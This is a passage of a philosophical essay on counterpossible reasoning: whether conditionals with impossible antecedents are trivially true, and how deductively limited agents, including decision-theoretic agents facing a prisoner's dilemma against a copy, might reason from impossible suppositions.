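# Counterpossible reasoning: how agents with limited deduction can reason from impossible suppositions

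## What is a counterpossible, and why would an agent need one?

Counterpossible reasoning is reasoning about what would follow if something impossible were true. Philosophers disagree over whether anyone can do it well or badly, because under the standard theories of "if", all such reasoning is trivially correct. Decision theorists encountered the same puzzle in studying how an agent compares its options. The agent has to ask what would happen if it took each option, but when a fixed program determines what it does, all but one of those suppositions are impossible.

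A counterpossible is a kind of counterfactual, which is a statement of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals gives the example "If cats were able to talk, they would complain a lot." Despite the name, the antecedent need not be false. A doctor can say that if Jones had taken arsenic he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now, and mean this as evidence that Jones did take arsenic. More often the speaker thinks the antecedent is false and wants to know what else would have been different.

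A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek sorts examples by the kind of impossibility in his survey *Counterpossibles*. "If water were hydrogen peroxide, life would not exist" has a metaphysically impossible antecedent, since water could not have been another substance. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger" has a mathematically impossible one. Squaring the circle means constructing a square equal in area to a given circle with only a compass and straightedge, which mathematicians have proved impossible. The first sentence sounds true and the second sounds false. Kocurek follows the usual practice of reserving the word for antecedents that are at least metaphysically impossible. This excludes faster-than-light travel, because the laws of physics might have been different.

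A short program that adds 2 and 3 and returns the sum provably returns 5. "If this program had returned 7, the next line would have printed an error" is therefore a counterpossible, provided that "program" means the algorithm and not the machine running it. A stray particle could flip a bit in the machine's memory and put a 7 on the screen, but the algorithm, carried out correctly, cannot return 7. A counterpossible whose antecedent is a false statement of logic or mathematics is called a logical counterfactual. In decision theory, the false statement is nearly always about what some algorithm outputs.

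### Why deduction does not help

One can't evaluate a counterpossible by adding its antecedent to everything else one knows, because the result is a contradiction, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. This is called the principle of explosion, and its proof takes two steps. Suppose both A and not-A. From A, one may infer "A or B" for any B. Since not-A rules out A, B follows. In the case of the little program, it follows from arithmetic that the program returns 5, but the supposition is that it returns 7, and 5 is not 7. From this contradiction one can derive that the next line prints an error, that it does not, and any other statement, however unrelated to the program.

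Vacuists think that all counterpossibles are trivially true. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a case where this seems plainly wrong. P = NP is the hypothesis that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly. Soares and Fallenstein observe that it is easy to imagine how the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP were true, and that this counterfactual would still seem sound after somebody had proved P = NP false. Yet from a false P = NP, one can equally well deduce that the cryptography would hold. Vacuists accept this, but anyone who wants to use counterpossibles to choose between actions can't accept it, because every action would then lead to every outcome.

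### Reasoners who do not know what follows

People often suppose impossible things without any of this happening, because they do not see the impossibility. Suppose a program computes the googolth decimal digit of pi (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros) and returns "odd" or "even". The program may be a dozen lines long, and a reader may understand every line, but no known method would let a computer finish the calculation. So the reader doesn't know the output, even though it follows from what they know.

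A reasoner for whom that could not happen would be logically omniscient, meaning that it would know every logical consequence of what it believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic*, standard formal models of knowledge assume that an agent knows every theorem of its logic and everything that follows from anything else it knows, which is beyond any finite mind. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka pointed out in a 1962 book that someone may know that p and fail to see that p entails q, particularly when the two statements are complicated. He later suggested that such a person treats as possible some worlds that contain hidden contradictions, which he called "impossible possible worlds".

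Probability theory makes the same idealisation, though less obviously. To judge how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, one needs the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, which requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a box that takes in a ball and, through a Rube Goldberg machine, drops it out of one of two chutes. Ordinary probability can handle uncertainty about which machine is inside. But a reasoner may know exactly which machine is inside and still be unable to work out where the ball will come out. This is logical uncertainty, uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has, and almost all practical reasoning involves some of it. A deductively limited agent, one that can draw only some of the consequences of its beliefs in the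 time it has, always has some logical uncertainty.

Careless use of explosion can still lead to absurd conclusions here. In *Logical Uncertainty*, Bloom and Demski imagine an agent betting on whether a digit of pi is odd or even. It gives each answer a probability of 0.5. One of the answers is wrong; call it Q. Since Q is false, Q implies that the agent will win a billion dollars. Q has a probability of 0.5, so the bet is worth at least 500 million dollars. The mistake is giving Q a probability of 0.5. "Odd" and "even" each have that probability, but the agent already knows that Q, described as "the wrong answer", is false. To apply explosion to "odd", the agent would first have to refute "odd", which requires a computation it cannot do.

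So a limited agent can reason from an impossible supposition as long as it has not discovered that the supposition is impossible. It explores "the digit is odd" and "the digit is even" side by side, and drops one if it finds a contradiction. But an agent may also suppose something it knows to be impossible, as when it has a proof that the program returns 5 and asks what would have happened if it had returned 7. It already knows of the contradiction, and dropping the supposition would mean refusing to answer. It therefore needs a rule about which of its other beliefs to give up while it supposes, and neither logic nor probability theory supplies one. If somebody published a disproof of P = NP, the sentence about P = NP would move from the first situation to the second, and Soares and Fallenstein report the intuition that the sentence would still be true.

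Much of the formal work on both situations uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The axioms cover zero, the next number after any number, addition, multiplication and the principle of induction. The language of PA can also describe computations. For example, some sentence of arithmetic is true exactly when the Rube Goldberg machine drops the ball into the top chute, so an agent's uncertainty about the machine can be expressed as uncertainty about that sentence.

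A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains, for every sentence of its language, either that sentence or its negation. PA is not complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that, by the first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has statements that it can neither prove nor refute. Many different complete theories therefore extend PA, and they differ on the sentences that PA leaves open. But they all agree on the output of any program that halts. If a program halts with output 5, PA proves that it does, so no complete theory that extends PA contains the sentence that it outputs 7.

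### The options an agent does not take

To choose well, an agent would seem to need to list its available actions, work out what would happen if it took each one, and take the one with the best result. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the second step is obscure even in the simplest setting, a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment. Such an agent will take exactly one action. Suppose its decision algorithm, A, returns "cooperate" in the situation at hand. Then "A returns 'defect'" is false in the same way as "the sum program returns 7".

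An agent that is still deliberating usually doesn't know what it will do, so it can treat its options as unknowns, like digits of pi it hasn't computed. That may be good enough for some practical purposes. But Soares and Fallenstein want to know what "the best available action" means, and they look for the answer in an idealised procedure that nobody could run. A procedure with no limit on its deductions can compute A's output, so it knows which of its suppositions are impossible. A more limited agent is in the same position if it proves what it will do before doing it.

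What one supposes can change the decision, and the standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy. It needs a little decision theory first. The usual way to score an option is by its expected utility, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a and s),

where a is the act and s runs over the possible states of the world. Decision theorists disagree about how to read "if a". In evidential decision theory (EDT) it is an ordinary conditional probability, P(s | a), which treats the act as a piece of evidence about the world. In causal decision theory (CDT) only what the act brings about counts. The readings differ when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* compares this to tossing a coin of unknown bias: heads on one toss is evidence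 of heads on the next, but it does nothing to the next toss.

Now suppose two identical deterministic agents play once without communicating, and each knows that the other is identical. The entries are the first agent's payoffs.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

An agent that follows CDT reasons that its own act has no effect on the copy's, so the copy cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is worth 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p. Defecting is worth 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever p is, so the agent defects, the copy does too, and each gets 1.

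Suppose instead that the agent takes into account that it and the copy run the same algorithm on the same input. Both do whatever that algorithm returns, which rules out the outcomes worth 3 and 0. That leaves 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so the agent cooperates.

EDT also leads to cooperation, because the agent's cooperating is conclusive evidence that the copy cooperates. But EDT relies on correlation, which can also exist where no two systems share an algorithm. For example, a medical condition and a pleasant habit can have a common cause without either affecting the other. Giving up the habit would then be evidence of better health without improving it, and EDT can still recommend giving it up. EDT also can't evaluate actions that the agent is certain it won't take, because P(s | a) is the probability of s and a together divided by the probability of a, which is undefined when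 the probability of a is zero. Functional decision theory (FDT), a later proposal, starts from the shared algorithm.

Many causal decision theorists know all this and still defend defection. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (David Lewis, 1979) uses a version of the game in which each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million if and only if the other declines the thousand. Lewis holds that taking the thousand (he calls it "ratting") is rational no matter how alike the prisoners are or how certain they are of deciding alike, because each prisoner "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a related reply to the complaint that cooperators end up richer, which is that such problems reward irrationality, and a person who cooperated would still have done better by defecting.

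The two readings of "if" can also conflict when the players are not perfect copies. Lewis calculates that with his payoffs they conflict as soon as the agent's average confidence that the prisoners will decide alike exceeds 0.5005. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold is higher. If the other player matches the agent's move with probability q, whichever move it makes, cooperating has a conditional expectation of 2q and defecting one of 3 − 2q, so cooperating has the higher expectation once q exceeds 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers make the same move they predict the agent will make, its conditional expectation is 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

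Both sides of this dispute calculate correctly but start from different suppositions. If the supposition is about the algorithm, the outcome worth 3 would require one algorithm to give two different outputs on the same input. A defender of CDT can avoid this by supposing instead that the agent's hand moves differently this once, despite its program. That supposition is coherent and leaves the copy's move unchanged, and under it 2p + 1 is the right figure. Soares and Fallenstein think it is the wrong supposition for someone making a choice, because deliberation settles the algorithm's output, and both players act on that output. If they are right, the reasoning that leads to cooperation starts from a logical falsehood and needs an account of counterpossibles, which Lewis's reasoning does not need.

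### Two questions from a research agenda

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 research agenda lists technical questions that they considered important for building reliable artificial agents. Under the heading "Logical Counterfactuals", they suppose that a deterministic decision procedure selects a different action from the one it really selects. They ask what this implies about other algorithms, and whether anyone can formalise such counterfactuals satisfactorily. The implication is easy to see for an exact copy of the procedure, but less clear for an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming language, or one that does the same thing as the agent only 98 per cent of the time.

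In a question headed "Impossible Possibilities", Soares and Fallenstein consider agents that have not yet found the contradictions in what they suppose. They ask how deductively limited reasoners can approximate reasoning according to a probability distribution over complete theories of logic. Such a distribution assigns coherent probabilities, meaning that they respect all the logical relations among sentences, but no limited agent can achieve full coherence. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a limited agent could instead use assignments of truth values that look consistent so far, and discard each one as soon as a contradiction appears.

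Soares and Fallenstein expected progress on logical uncertainty to help with logical counterfactuals, and wrote in the agenda that a theory of logical uncertainty seems necessary for a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning. Such a theory may not be enough, because an agent that discards a supposition when it finds a contradiction would also discard every action it can prove it will not take. In their 2015 paper, they ask which laws of logic would fail if an algorithm's output were different from its actual output, and they allow that the question may be meaningless.

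## Are all counterpossibles trivially true?

The standard theory of counterfactuals makes every counterpossible true, as a side effect of how it treats ordinary counterfactuals. Robert Stalnaker proposed the theory in 1968 and David Lewis developed his own version in 1973. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, illustrate it with the claim that John's train would have been on time if it hadn't snowed last night. To evaluate this, one considers the possible worlds where it didn't snow but which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual world. The claim is true if the train is on time in all of them. In general:

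"If A were so, C would be so" is true exactly when C holds at all the closest possible worlds where A holds.

"Closest" means most similar in the respects that matter in the context.

Now let A be impossible. Then A holds at no possible world, so there are no closest A-worlds. The condition requires C to hold at all of them, which is true because there are none where C fails. So the conditional is true. The same reasoning works for not-C, so "if A, C" and "if A, not C" are both true, whatever C is about. Kocurek quotes Lewis's suggestion that one may respond to such an antecedent with a shrug and say, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

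### The case for accepting this

One might suspect that this is an accident of the definition. Lewis could have required that there be at least one A-world, which would have made all counterpossibles false. The most prominent defender of vacuism, Timothy Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, argues that the result follows from much more general assumptions:

1. The truth of "if A, C" depends only on which possible worlds A holds at and which possible worlds C holds at.
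2. Where A is false, it doesn't matter whether C holds, because the conditional concerns only what would be so if A were so.
3. If A is impossible, there are no A-worlds, and so no A-worlds where C holds. Every counterpossible is alike in this respect, so they all have the same truth value.
4. "If A, A" is always true, even when A is impossible.
5. So every counterpossible is true.

Williamson also gives a shorter argument for vacuism, which starts from the principle that if A could not hold without C, then A would not hold without C. An impossible A could not hold at all, so it could not hold without C, and "if A, C" follows. But the principle gets its plausibility from cases like "if cats were purple, they would be coloured", where the antecedent is possible. Someone who doubts vacuism can accept the principle for those cases and reject it when the antecedent is impossible.

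Lewis argued that a counterfactual is always true if its antecedent is a logical contradiction. People develop a supposition A by drawing deductions from it, so whatever follows logically from the counterfactual consequences of A should also be a counterfactual consequence of A. A contradiction is a consequence of itself, and by the principle of explosion everything follows from it, so everything is a counterfactual consequence of a contradiction. Berto and colleagues reject the rule about deductions. They think it is wrong to say that if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be raining and not raining. They replace the rule with one that allows the same deductions whenever the antecedent is possible, which preserves ordinary counterfactual reasoning.

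Williamson objects that this would make the conditional very strange. It would follow a strong, simple logic when its antecedent is possible and a different one on the rare occasions when it is impossible, and it is hard to see how speakers came to use such a conditional. He makes a similar point about the names "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", which both refer to Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it continued on its course, then it would have hit Phosphorus, and the choice of name doesn't seem to matter. Yet Berto and colleagues have to deny that one can always swap the names, because they hold that if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would still have been Phosphorus. They reply that the rocket argument has an unstated premise, that the rocket could have continued on its course.

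This objection has some force, but it is about elegance. Berto and colleagues use a single rule for the conditional, whether or not the antecedent is possible. The rule ranges over impossible worlds as well as possible ones, but a constraint excludes the impossible worlds when the antecedent is possible. This semantics is less simple than Lewis's theory, and whether the added complexity is justified depends on how good the evidence is that some counterpossibles are false.

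### Hobbes and the sick children

The best-known evidence against the standard theory is an example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan. It seems true that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, since they couldn't have known and had more urgent worries. It seems false that they would have cared. The standard theory counts both conditionals as true.

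Williamson finds this tempting and describes how he considers the example. He imagines Hobbes doing geometry alone in his room, asks himself whether the children would have cared, and answers no. He then rejects "they would have cared" because it conflicts with that answer. At no point does he consider that squaring the circle is impossible, and he could have imagined Hobbes carrying out a possible construction in much the same way.

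In Williamson's view, people normally assess a conditional by supposing the antecedent and then judging the consequent. This leads them to use a heuristic, a quick and mostly reliable rule: having accepted "if A, C", reject "if A, not C". If the conditional they accepted was true, the rule makes them reject a truth only when A is impossible. Such cases are rare enough in daily life that people keep using the rule.

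An arithmetical example shows the misfire more clearly. "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3" sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But 288 is a multiple of 3. If 289 were too, their difference, 1, would be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1, which is 290. Both derivations are sound, but people stop at the shorter one. Williamson calls this a race between the contradictories. When a supposition A implies both C and not-C, people accept whichever they reach first and reject the other before deriving it.

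Williamson compares this to the history of "every". Logicians took centuries to agree that "every unicorn is hornless" is true, since there are no unicorns to be exceptions. It sounds false because "every unicorn has a horn" comes to mind first. He thinks a theory of "every" designed to fit that first impression would have been a bad one.

Berto and colleagues offer a pair of conditionals for which the heuristic predicts the wrong impression: "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining." By the heuristic these should sound incompatible, but both sound true. Williamson can answer that people sometimes override the heuristic, and that they do so here because the contradiction is obvious. He uses the same pair himself to argue that even his opponents must admit that the heuristic sometimes fails. Kocurek objects that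 if people can override the heuristic whenever the data require it, it is hard to say what would count against Williamson's account. Kocurek also observes that many philosophers know that nobody could square the circle, accept "every golden mountain is a valley", and still judge some counterpossibles false. This is a gap in Williamson's explanation, though he warns that some unease will remain after one has seen through a heuristic.

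Other vacuists appeal to what speakers convey in conversation. A speaker who says "if you lose, you lose" utters a triviality to convey something else, such as that losing is no disaster, and perhaps counterpossibles work in the same way. But effects of this kind tend to vanish under negation. "It's not the case that if you lose, you lose" sounds terrible, whereas it sounds fine to deny that Hobbes would have ended world hunger if he had squared the circle. Puczyłowski (2024) argues that a Gricean defence of this kind won't work, but that one based on heuristics might.

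Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, argues that the heuristic creates a problem for Williamson's own account of how people know what is necessary. Williamson holds that a statement is necessary if and only if it would be true whatever else were the case, and that this is how people can know what is necessary. Torza applies this to the necessary truth that Hesperus is Phosphorus. To check that it is necessary, one has to check that it would hold under every supposition, including that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. Under that supposition one naturally accepts that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. The heuristic then leads one to reject the claim that Hesperus would still have been Phosphorus, and so to conclude that the identity is not necessary. The same steps apply to any necessary truth, so people who reasoned this way would judge everything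 to be contingent, which they evidently don't.

Torza proposes that people follow a weaker rule: they reject one of two incompatible consequences only when the supposition is consistent. This removes the problem and is compatible with vacuism. However, it also seems to remove Williamson's explanation of the Hobbes example, which requires people to reject a true counterpossible. The weaker rule gives them no reason to do so once they recognise that the supposition is inconsistent. A vacuist could say that people apply the rule to any supposition that looks consistent at first, but this would not explain the judgments of philosophers who know that the supposition is inconsistent.

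### Proofs that use false suppositions

Williamson's best positive evidence comes from mathematics. To prove that there is no largest prime, suppose that p is the largest, and let p! be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to p. Dividing p! + 1 by any whole number from 2 to p leaves a remainder of 1, so no prime up to p divides it. If there are no larger primes, p! + 1 must itself be prime. But it is larger than p, so it must be composite. A mathematician explaining the proof can naturally say that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, and also that it would be composite. These statements should both be true, although they have the same antecedent and incompatible consequents.

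Vacuists count every counterpossible as true, so they can easily explain why those in the proof about primes are true. Their opponents have a harder task. To say that "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" is false, they must deny that all of arithmetic still holds under the supposition, yet the proof about primes assumes that it does. Kocurek reports that Berto and colleagues appeal to context, because speakers hold mathematics fixed when they are doing a proof and need not do so elsewhere. Williamson replies that if context worked like this, the conclusion that p! + 1 would be both prime and composite should move listeners to a context where mathematics is not fixed. In fact, the proof remains compelling.

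Vacuists have to explain why a mathematician can't use just any counterpossible in a proof if all of them are true. Williamson has a good answer, which is that each step in a proof must be something the reader can already see to be justified, not merely true. On his view, it is true that if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5, but Andrew Wiles could not have shortened his proof of the theorem by citing that sentence. So counterpossibles can still be informative if vacuism is true.

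### Oracles and undecidable problems

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes the argument away from intuitions about Hobbes and towards an established branch of mathematics. A problem is algorithmically decidable if some mechanical procedure always gives the right yes-or-no answer after finitely many steps. Three problems that are not decidable matter here:

- the validity problem: which sentences of predicate logic are logically valid?
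- the halting problem: will a computer eventually halt on a given input?
- arithmetical truth: which sentences of arithmetic are true?

Alan Turing showed that no Turing machine, his abstract model of a computer, can solve the halting problem, and no Turing machine can solve the other two either. By the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can decide anything that any algorithm can, so no algorithm solves any of the three.

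Relative computability theory compares undecidable problems with one another. Its main tool is the oracle, an imaginary device that stores the correct answer to every question about some problem. An oracle machine is a Turing machine that can consult such a device. With an oracle for the validity problem, a machine can answer every question about halting but not every question about arithmetical truth. Mathematicians therefore say that the halting problem is reducible to the validity problem and that arithmetical truth is not.

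The textbooks explain reducibility with counterfactuals. Martin Davis, in a textbook from 1958, introduces the subject by asking "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" Put in this way, the two results are:

- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too. (True.)
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too. (False.)

Both antecedents are impossible, and not just because of limited technology or the laws of nature. Jenny argues that algorithms are abstract objects, which exist necessarily or not at all, so if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there could not have been one. Vacuists must therefore say that both sentences are true. If reducibility is the relation these sentences describe, vacuism also implies that any two undecidable problems are reducible to each other, which leaves the theory with nothing to study.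 Jenny thinks philosophers should have the humility not to draw such conclusions about a working science.

A vacuist's obvious reply is that the mathematicians mean something else, and Jenny considers seven suggestions for what that might be. One is that the sentences are disguised claims of necessity, of the form "necessarily, if this is so, that is so". Claims of that form stay true when one adds to the "if" part. If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable but arithmetical truth would not. If this were a claim of necessity, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable on the supposition that it and the validity problem were both decidable, which is absurd.

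Another suggestion, that the sentences are about exotic but possible machines, gives the wrong answers. A "Zeus machine" performs its first step in a minute, its next in half a minute, and so on, so it completes infinitely many steps in two minutes. It could list every valid sentence and then check whether a given one was on the list. But a Zeus machine could solve some pairs of undecidable problems equally well even though neither problem is reducible to the other. If the laws of nature allowed a Zeus machine for one, they would presumably allow it for the other, so on this reading each problem would count as reducible to the other.

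A third, much better paraphrase takes the true sentence to mean that there is an algorithm that would decide the halting problem if someone gave it complete information about the validity problem. This supposition is possible, since, as Jenny allows, a deity might know the answers and pass them on even though no algorithm could produce them. Jenny also grants that this analysis agrees with the mathematics about which problems are reducible to which. The remaining objection is about how people come to understand reducibility. Hartley Rogers, whose textbook was the standard one for a generation, first explains reducibility in counterfactual terms. He then shows that a narrower technical definition leaves out some cases that fit this explanation, and only after that introduces oracle machines. So readers must have grasped the counterfactual version first, and Jenny holds that they could not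 have done so if every such counterfactual were true.

This last step is weaker than the rest. Once a paraphrase with a possible antecedent gets every case right, vacuism threatens only a claim about how students learn the mathematics, not the mathematics itself. A vacuist can say that Rogers's readers used the same fallible heuristic as everyone else and that it led them to a good concept. But Jenny's case is still harder to dismiss than the Hobbes example, because experts agree on which of these counterpossibles are true and which are false, and their verdicts match theorems. Jenny also shows that the theory's own ranking of problems by difficulty can replace Lewis's closeness between worlds, so we don't need intuition to judge which suppositions are more remote. Even in that system, a counterfactual whose antecedent is an outright contradiction is trivially true.

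### Physics

Physicists often ask what the world would be like if some false theory were true. Most philosophers think the laws of physics could have been different, so they can treat these questions as being about possible situations. Necessitarians think the laws could not have been different, so for them "if spacetime were Newtonian, it would have Euclidean geometry" is a counterpossible. In *Counterpossible Reasoning in Physics*, Alastair Wilson (2021) asks whether physics therefore needs nontrivial counterpossibles.

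Wilson thinks that pretence is enough for testing theories. Physicists can pretend that a theory is possible while they explore what it implies, then drop the pretence, much as a mathematician supposes something for reductio. Pretence is less satisfactory for claims about causes. According to a popular account, the claim that the Sun causes the Earth to move in an ellipse is partly about what would happen if an intervention removed the Sun. Removing the Sun would violate the conservation of energy, so for a necessitarian this is another counterpossible. If such conditionals are true only within a pretence, the causal structure of the world is a pretence too.

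Wilson's last argument applies even if the laws could have been different. It concerns grounding, the non-causal dependence of one fact on a more basic one. The average momentum of the molecules in a gas grounds its pressure. Wilson takes this to mean that if an intervention raised the momentum, the pressure would rise, but if one somehow raised the pressure directly, the momentum would stay the same. The second intervention would break the link between molecular motion and pressure, which Wilson regards as metaphysically necessary. So one must either accept non-trivial counterpossibles or deny that there is any objective grounding in physics, and Wilson considers the denial fairly radical.

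The argument is weakest in its step from grounding to interventions, which rests on an analogy with causation. A vacuist can agree that molecular motion explains pressure and not the reverse, but deny that this commits anyone to a view about what would happen if pressure rose without a change in molecular motion.

### What an agent still needs

None of this refutes either side. Suppose vacuists are right about the English word "if". An agent whose algorithm returns "cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma can't rank its options by asking which counterpossibles about "defect" are true, since all of them are. It still needs a way to rank them. Vacuism is a theory about what a conditional means, so it leaves open whether the agent could rank its options using some other relation between options and outcomes.

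Williamson's distinction between truth and information helps with part of this. An agent that hasn't yet worked out what it will do can learn something from a counterpossible, just as a student can from the steps of the proof about primes. But the student ultimately learns that the supposition is false. An agent that learns only that it will not defect still doesn't know whether defecting would have been worse.

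The agent could also copy the heuristic by accepting the first consequence it derives from each option and rejecting whatever conflicts with it. It would get a definite answer every time, but the answer would depend on its search order. An agent that started from 288 would conclude that 290 is divisible by 3 if 289 is, and an agent that started from the rule about successive numbers would conclude the opposite. In the same way, two agents with the same knowledge could derive different payoffs for the same options and rank them differently.

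Jenny's successful paraphrase suggests a more promising approach, which is to replace the impossible supposition with a possible one that preserves the distinctions one cares about. However, the ranking of undecidable problems can't be used for decisions, because all decidable problems, including any question that a program can settle by running the agent's algorithm until it halts, share the lowest rank.

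If vacuists are wrong, the agent is only slightly better off, because it then knows that some counterpossibles about its options are false, but not which ones. Berto and colleagues' basic semantics, for example, allows almost any set of impossible worlds to be the relevant one for a given impossible supposition, and the agent's choice depends on which set is relevant.

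## What could make one counterpossible true and another false?

If some counterpossibles are false, something has to determine what else would change under each impossible supposition. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek sorts the existing proposals into three families. One ranks impossible worlds by how similar they are to the actual world. Another extends models of causal dependence to allow changes to facts that could not have been different. According to the third, people who suppose something impossible are temporarily changing what their words mean.

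The supposition that 13 is not prime is a good test because it is plainly false yet seems to have consequences. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley 2017) takes it from a well-known case in biology. Some North American cicadas have 13-year life cycles and others have 17-year cycles. One explanation is that a prime cycle helps them avoid predators that also appear periodically. Cicadas with a 14-year cycle would coincide with predators on cycles of 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, whereas a 13-year cycle coincides only with cycles of 1 and 13. So it seems true that if 13 had not been prime, these cicadas would not have had 13-year cycles, but it seems false that if 13 had not been prime, 17 would not have been prime either.

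### Ranking impossible worlds

In *Impossible Worlds*, Nolan (1997) keeps Lewis's rule for counterfactuals but drops the word "possible", so the closest worlds where the antecedent holds may be impossible. An impossible world is a way things could not have been, where some impossible statements hold and others do not. Nolan suggests that every statement that cannot be true is true in some impossible world.

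Lewis rejected impossible worlds because he thought other worlds were as real as ours, so a contradiction in one would be a real contradiction. But most philosophers treat worlds as representations, such as sets of sentences. A set can contain the sentence "there is a round square table" even though no such table exists.

Kocurek, in *Hyperlogic*, sets out the formal version. A model has a set of worlds, some of which are possible, and a selection function f. For any supposition A and world w, f(A, w) is the set of A-worlds closest to w. Then:

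"If A were so, C would be so" is true at w exactly when C holds at every world in f(A, w).

At possible worlds, the truth of a compound sentence depends on its parts in the usual way. At impossible worlds, the model assigns a truth value to each sentence directly, so "A and B" can be true where A is false.

The worlds where 13 is not prime include what Nolan calls the explosion world, where every statement is true and which is about as unlike ours as a world could be. A world that differs from ours only in the factors of 13 is much closer, and 17 is still prime there, which gives the right answer about 17. It is harder to judge which world is closer in the cicada case. A world where the cicadas keep their 13-year cycles matches the actual insects better but loses the connection between factors and predators, while one where they evolve differently keeps that connection but changes the insects.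 Nolan relies on people's implicit grasp of which similarities matter, and admits he would have a hard time proving one of his own judgments of this kind to a sceptic.

He also considers a general restriction on the ranking, the strangeness of impossibility condition, under which every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible world. For example, someone who wonders what would happen if they had no legs does not consider worlds where walking is a mathematical operation. Like the constraint in Berto and colleagues' semantics, the condition prevents impossible worlds from affecting the truth of counterfactuals whose antecedents are possible.

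Nolan offered this as a conjecture and suspected that it sometimes fails. Kocurek reports a counterexample from David Vander Laan, in which a student writes a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', PA would be consistent" sounds false. But the antecedent is possible, because the computer could malfunction and print the word. Under the condition, the closest worlds where it prints the word are possible ones, where PA is still consistent, so the sentence is true. To hear it as false, one has to hold fixed that the computer works properly, which leads to an impossible world.

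The prisoner's dilemma against a copy raises the same issue. Suppose the agent defects, although its algorithm returns "cooperate". If the condition holds, the closest worlds are ones where the agent's hand slips or it runs some other algorithm. Kocurek points out that an agent violates the condition if it is certain that it would still have run its actual algorithm if it had chosen differently. The agent can avoid this conflict by making its supposition about the algorithm itself, since the condition doesn't restrict suppositions that are already impossible.

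Because Nolan admits a world for every impossibility, he has to admit worlds where any given rule of inference fails. Normally, if both B and C would be the case under some supposition, then B would be. Kocurek asks what would follow if every inference from "both" to "one of them" had failed. Even if both Priya and Quinn would then be sad, we can't conclude that Priya would be sad, because that uses the rule we are supposing has failed. In one of Nolan's examples, we suppose that the only two facts are that there is a red rose and that there is a red apple. Then there would be a red rose, and there would be a red apple, but it would not be the case that some flower is the same colour as some fruit, since that would be a third fact.

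Nolan accepts that almost none of the distinctive rules for conditionals still hold once impossible suppositions are allowed. "If A, A" probably does, and so does the inference from A and "if A, C" to C. Neither helps compare options, because "if A, A" is trivial and the inference requires A to be true.

Nolan replies that people already rely on rules that have exceptions. For example, if it rains, I'll take an umbrella, and if I take an umbrella, I won't lose it. I can normally infer that if it rains, I won't lose my umbrella, though this pattern of inference fails in some cases even in Lewis's theory. Similarly, if proving that pi is a fraction would make Nolan rich, it would also leave him with more than five dollars, because the nearest worlds where he proves it have ordinary finances. Nolan calls the decision to draw the umbrella conclusion "a matter of judgment, not of algorithm". That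 is a reasonable description of people, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to write a decision procedure.

Another approach is to weaken logic itself by adopting a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Nolan argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because one can suppose that the weaker logic's rules fail too. There is even a system in which "A, therefore A" is invalid. A logic that held at every impossible world would have hardly any rules left. So Nolan leaves logic unchanged and changes only the conditional, which lets him distinguish what a theory implies from what it commits its supporters to. Naive set theory is inconsistent, so in classical logic it implies that Nolan is a radioactive motorcycle, but it doesn't commit its supporters to that claim, because he would not be a motorcycle if the theory were true.

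Other philosophers protect the rules by treating suppositions about logic as trivial and allowing only other suppositions to be informative. This may not help an agent much, because supposing that a known program returns a different output from its actual one is close to supposing that a step of logic goes wrong.

### Altering a fact of arithmetic

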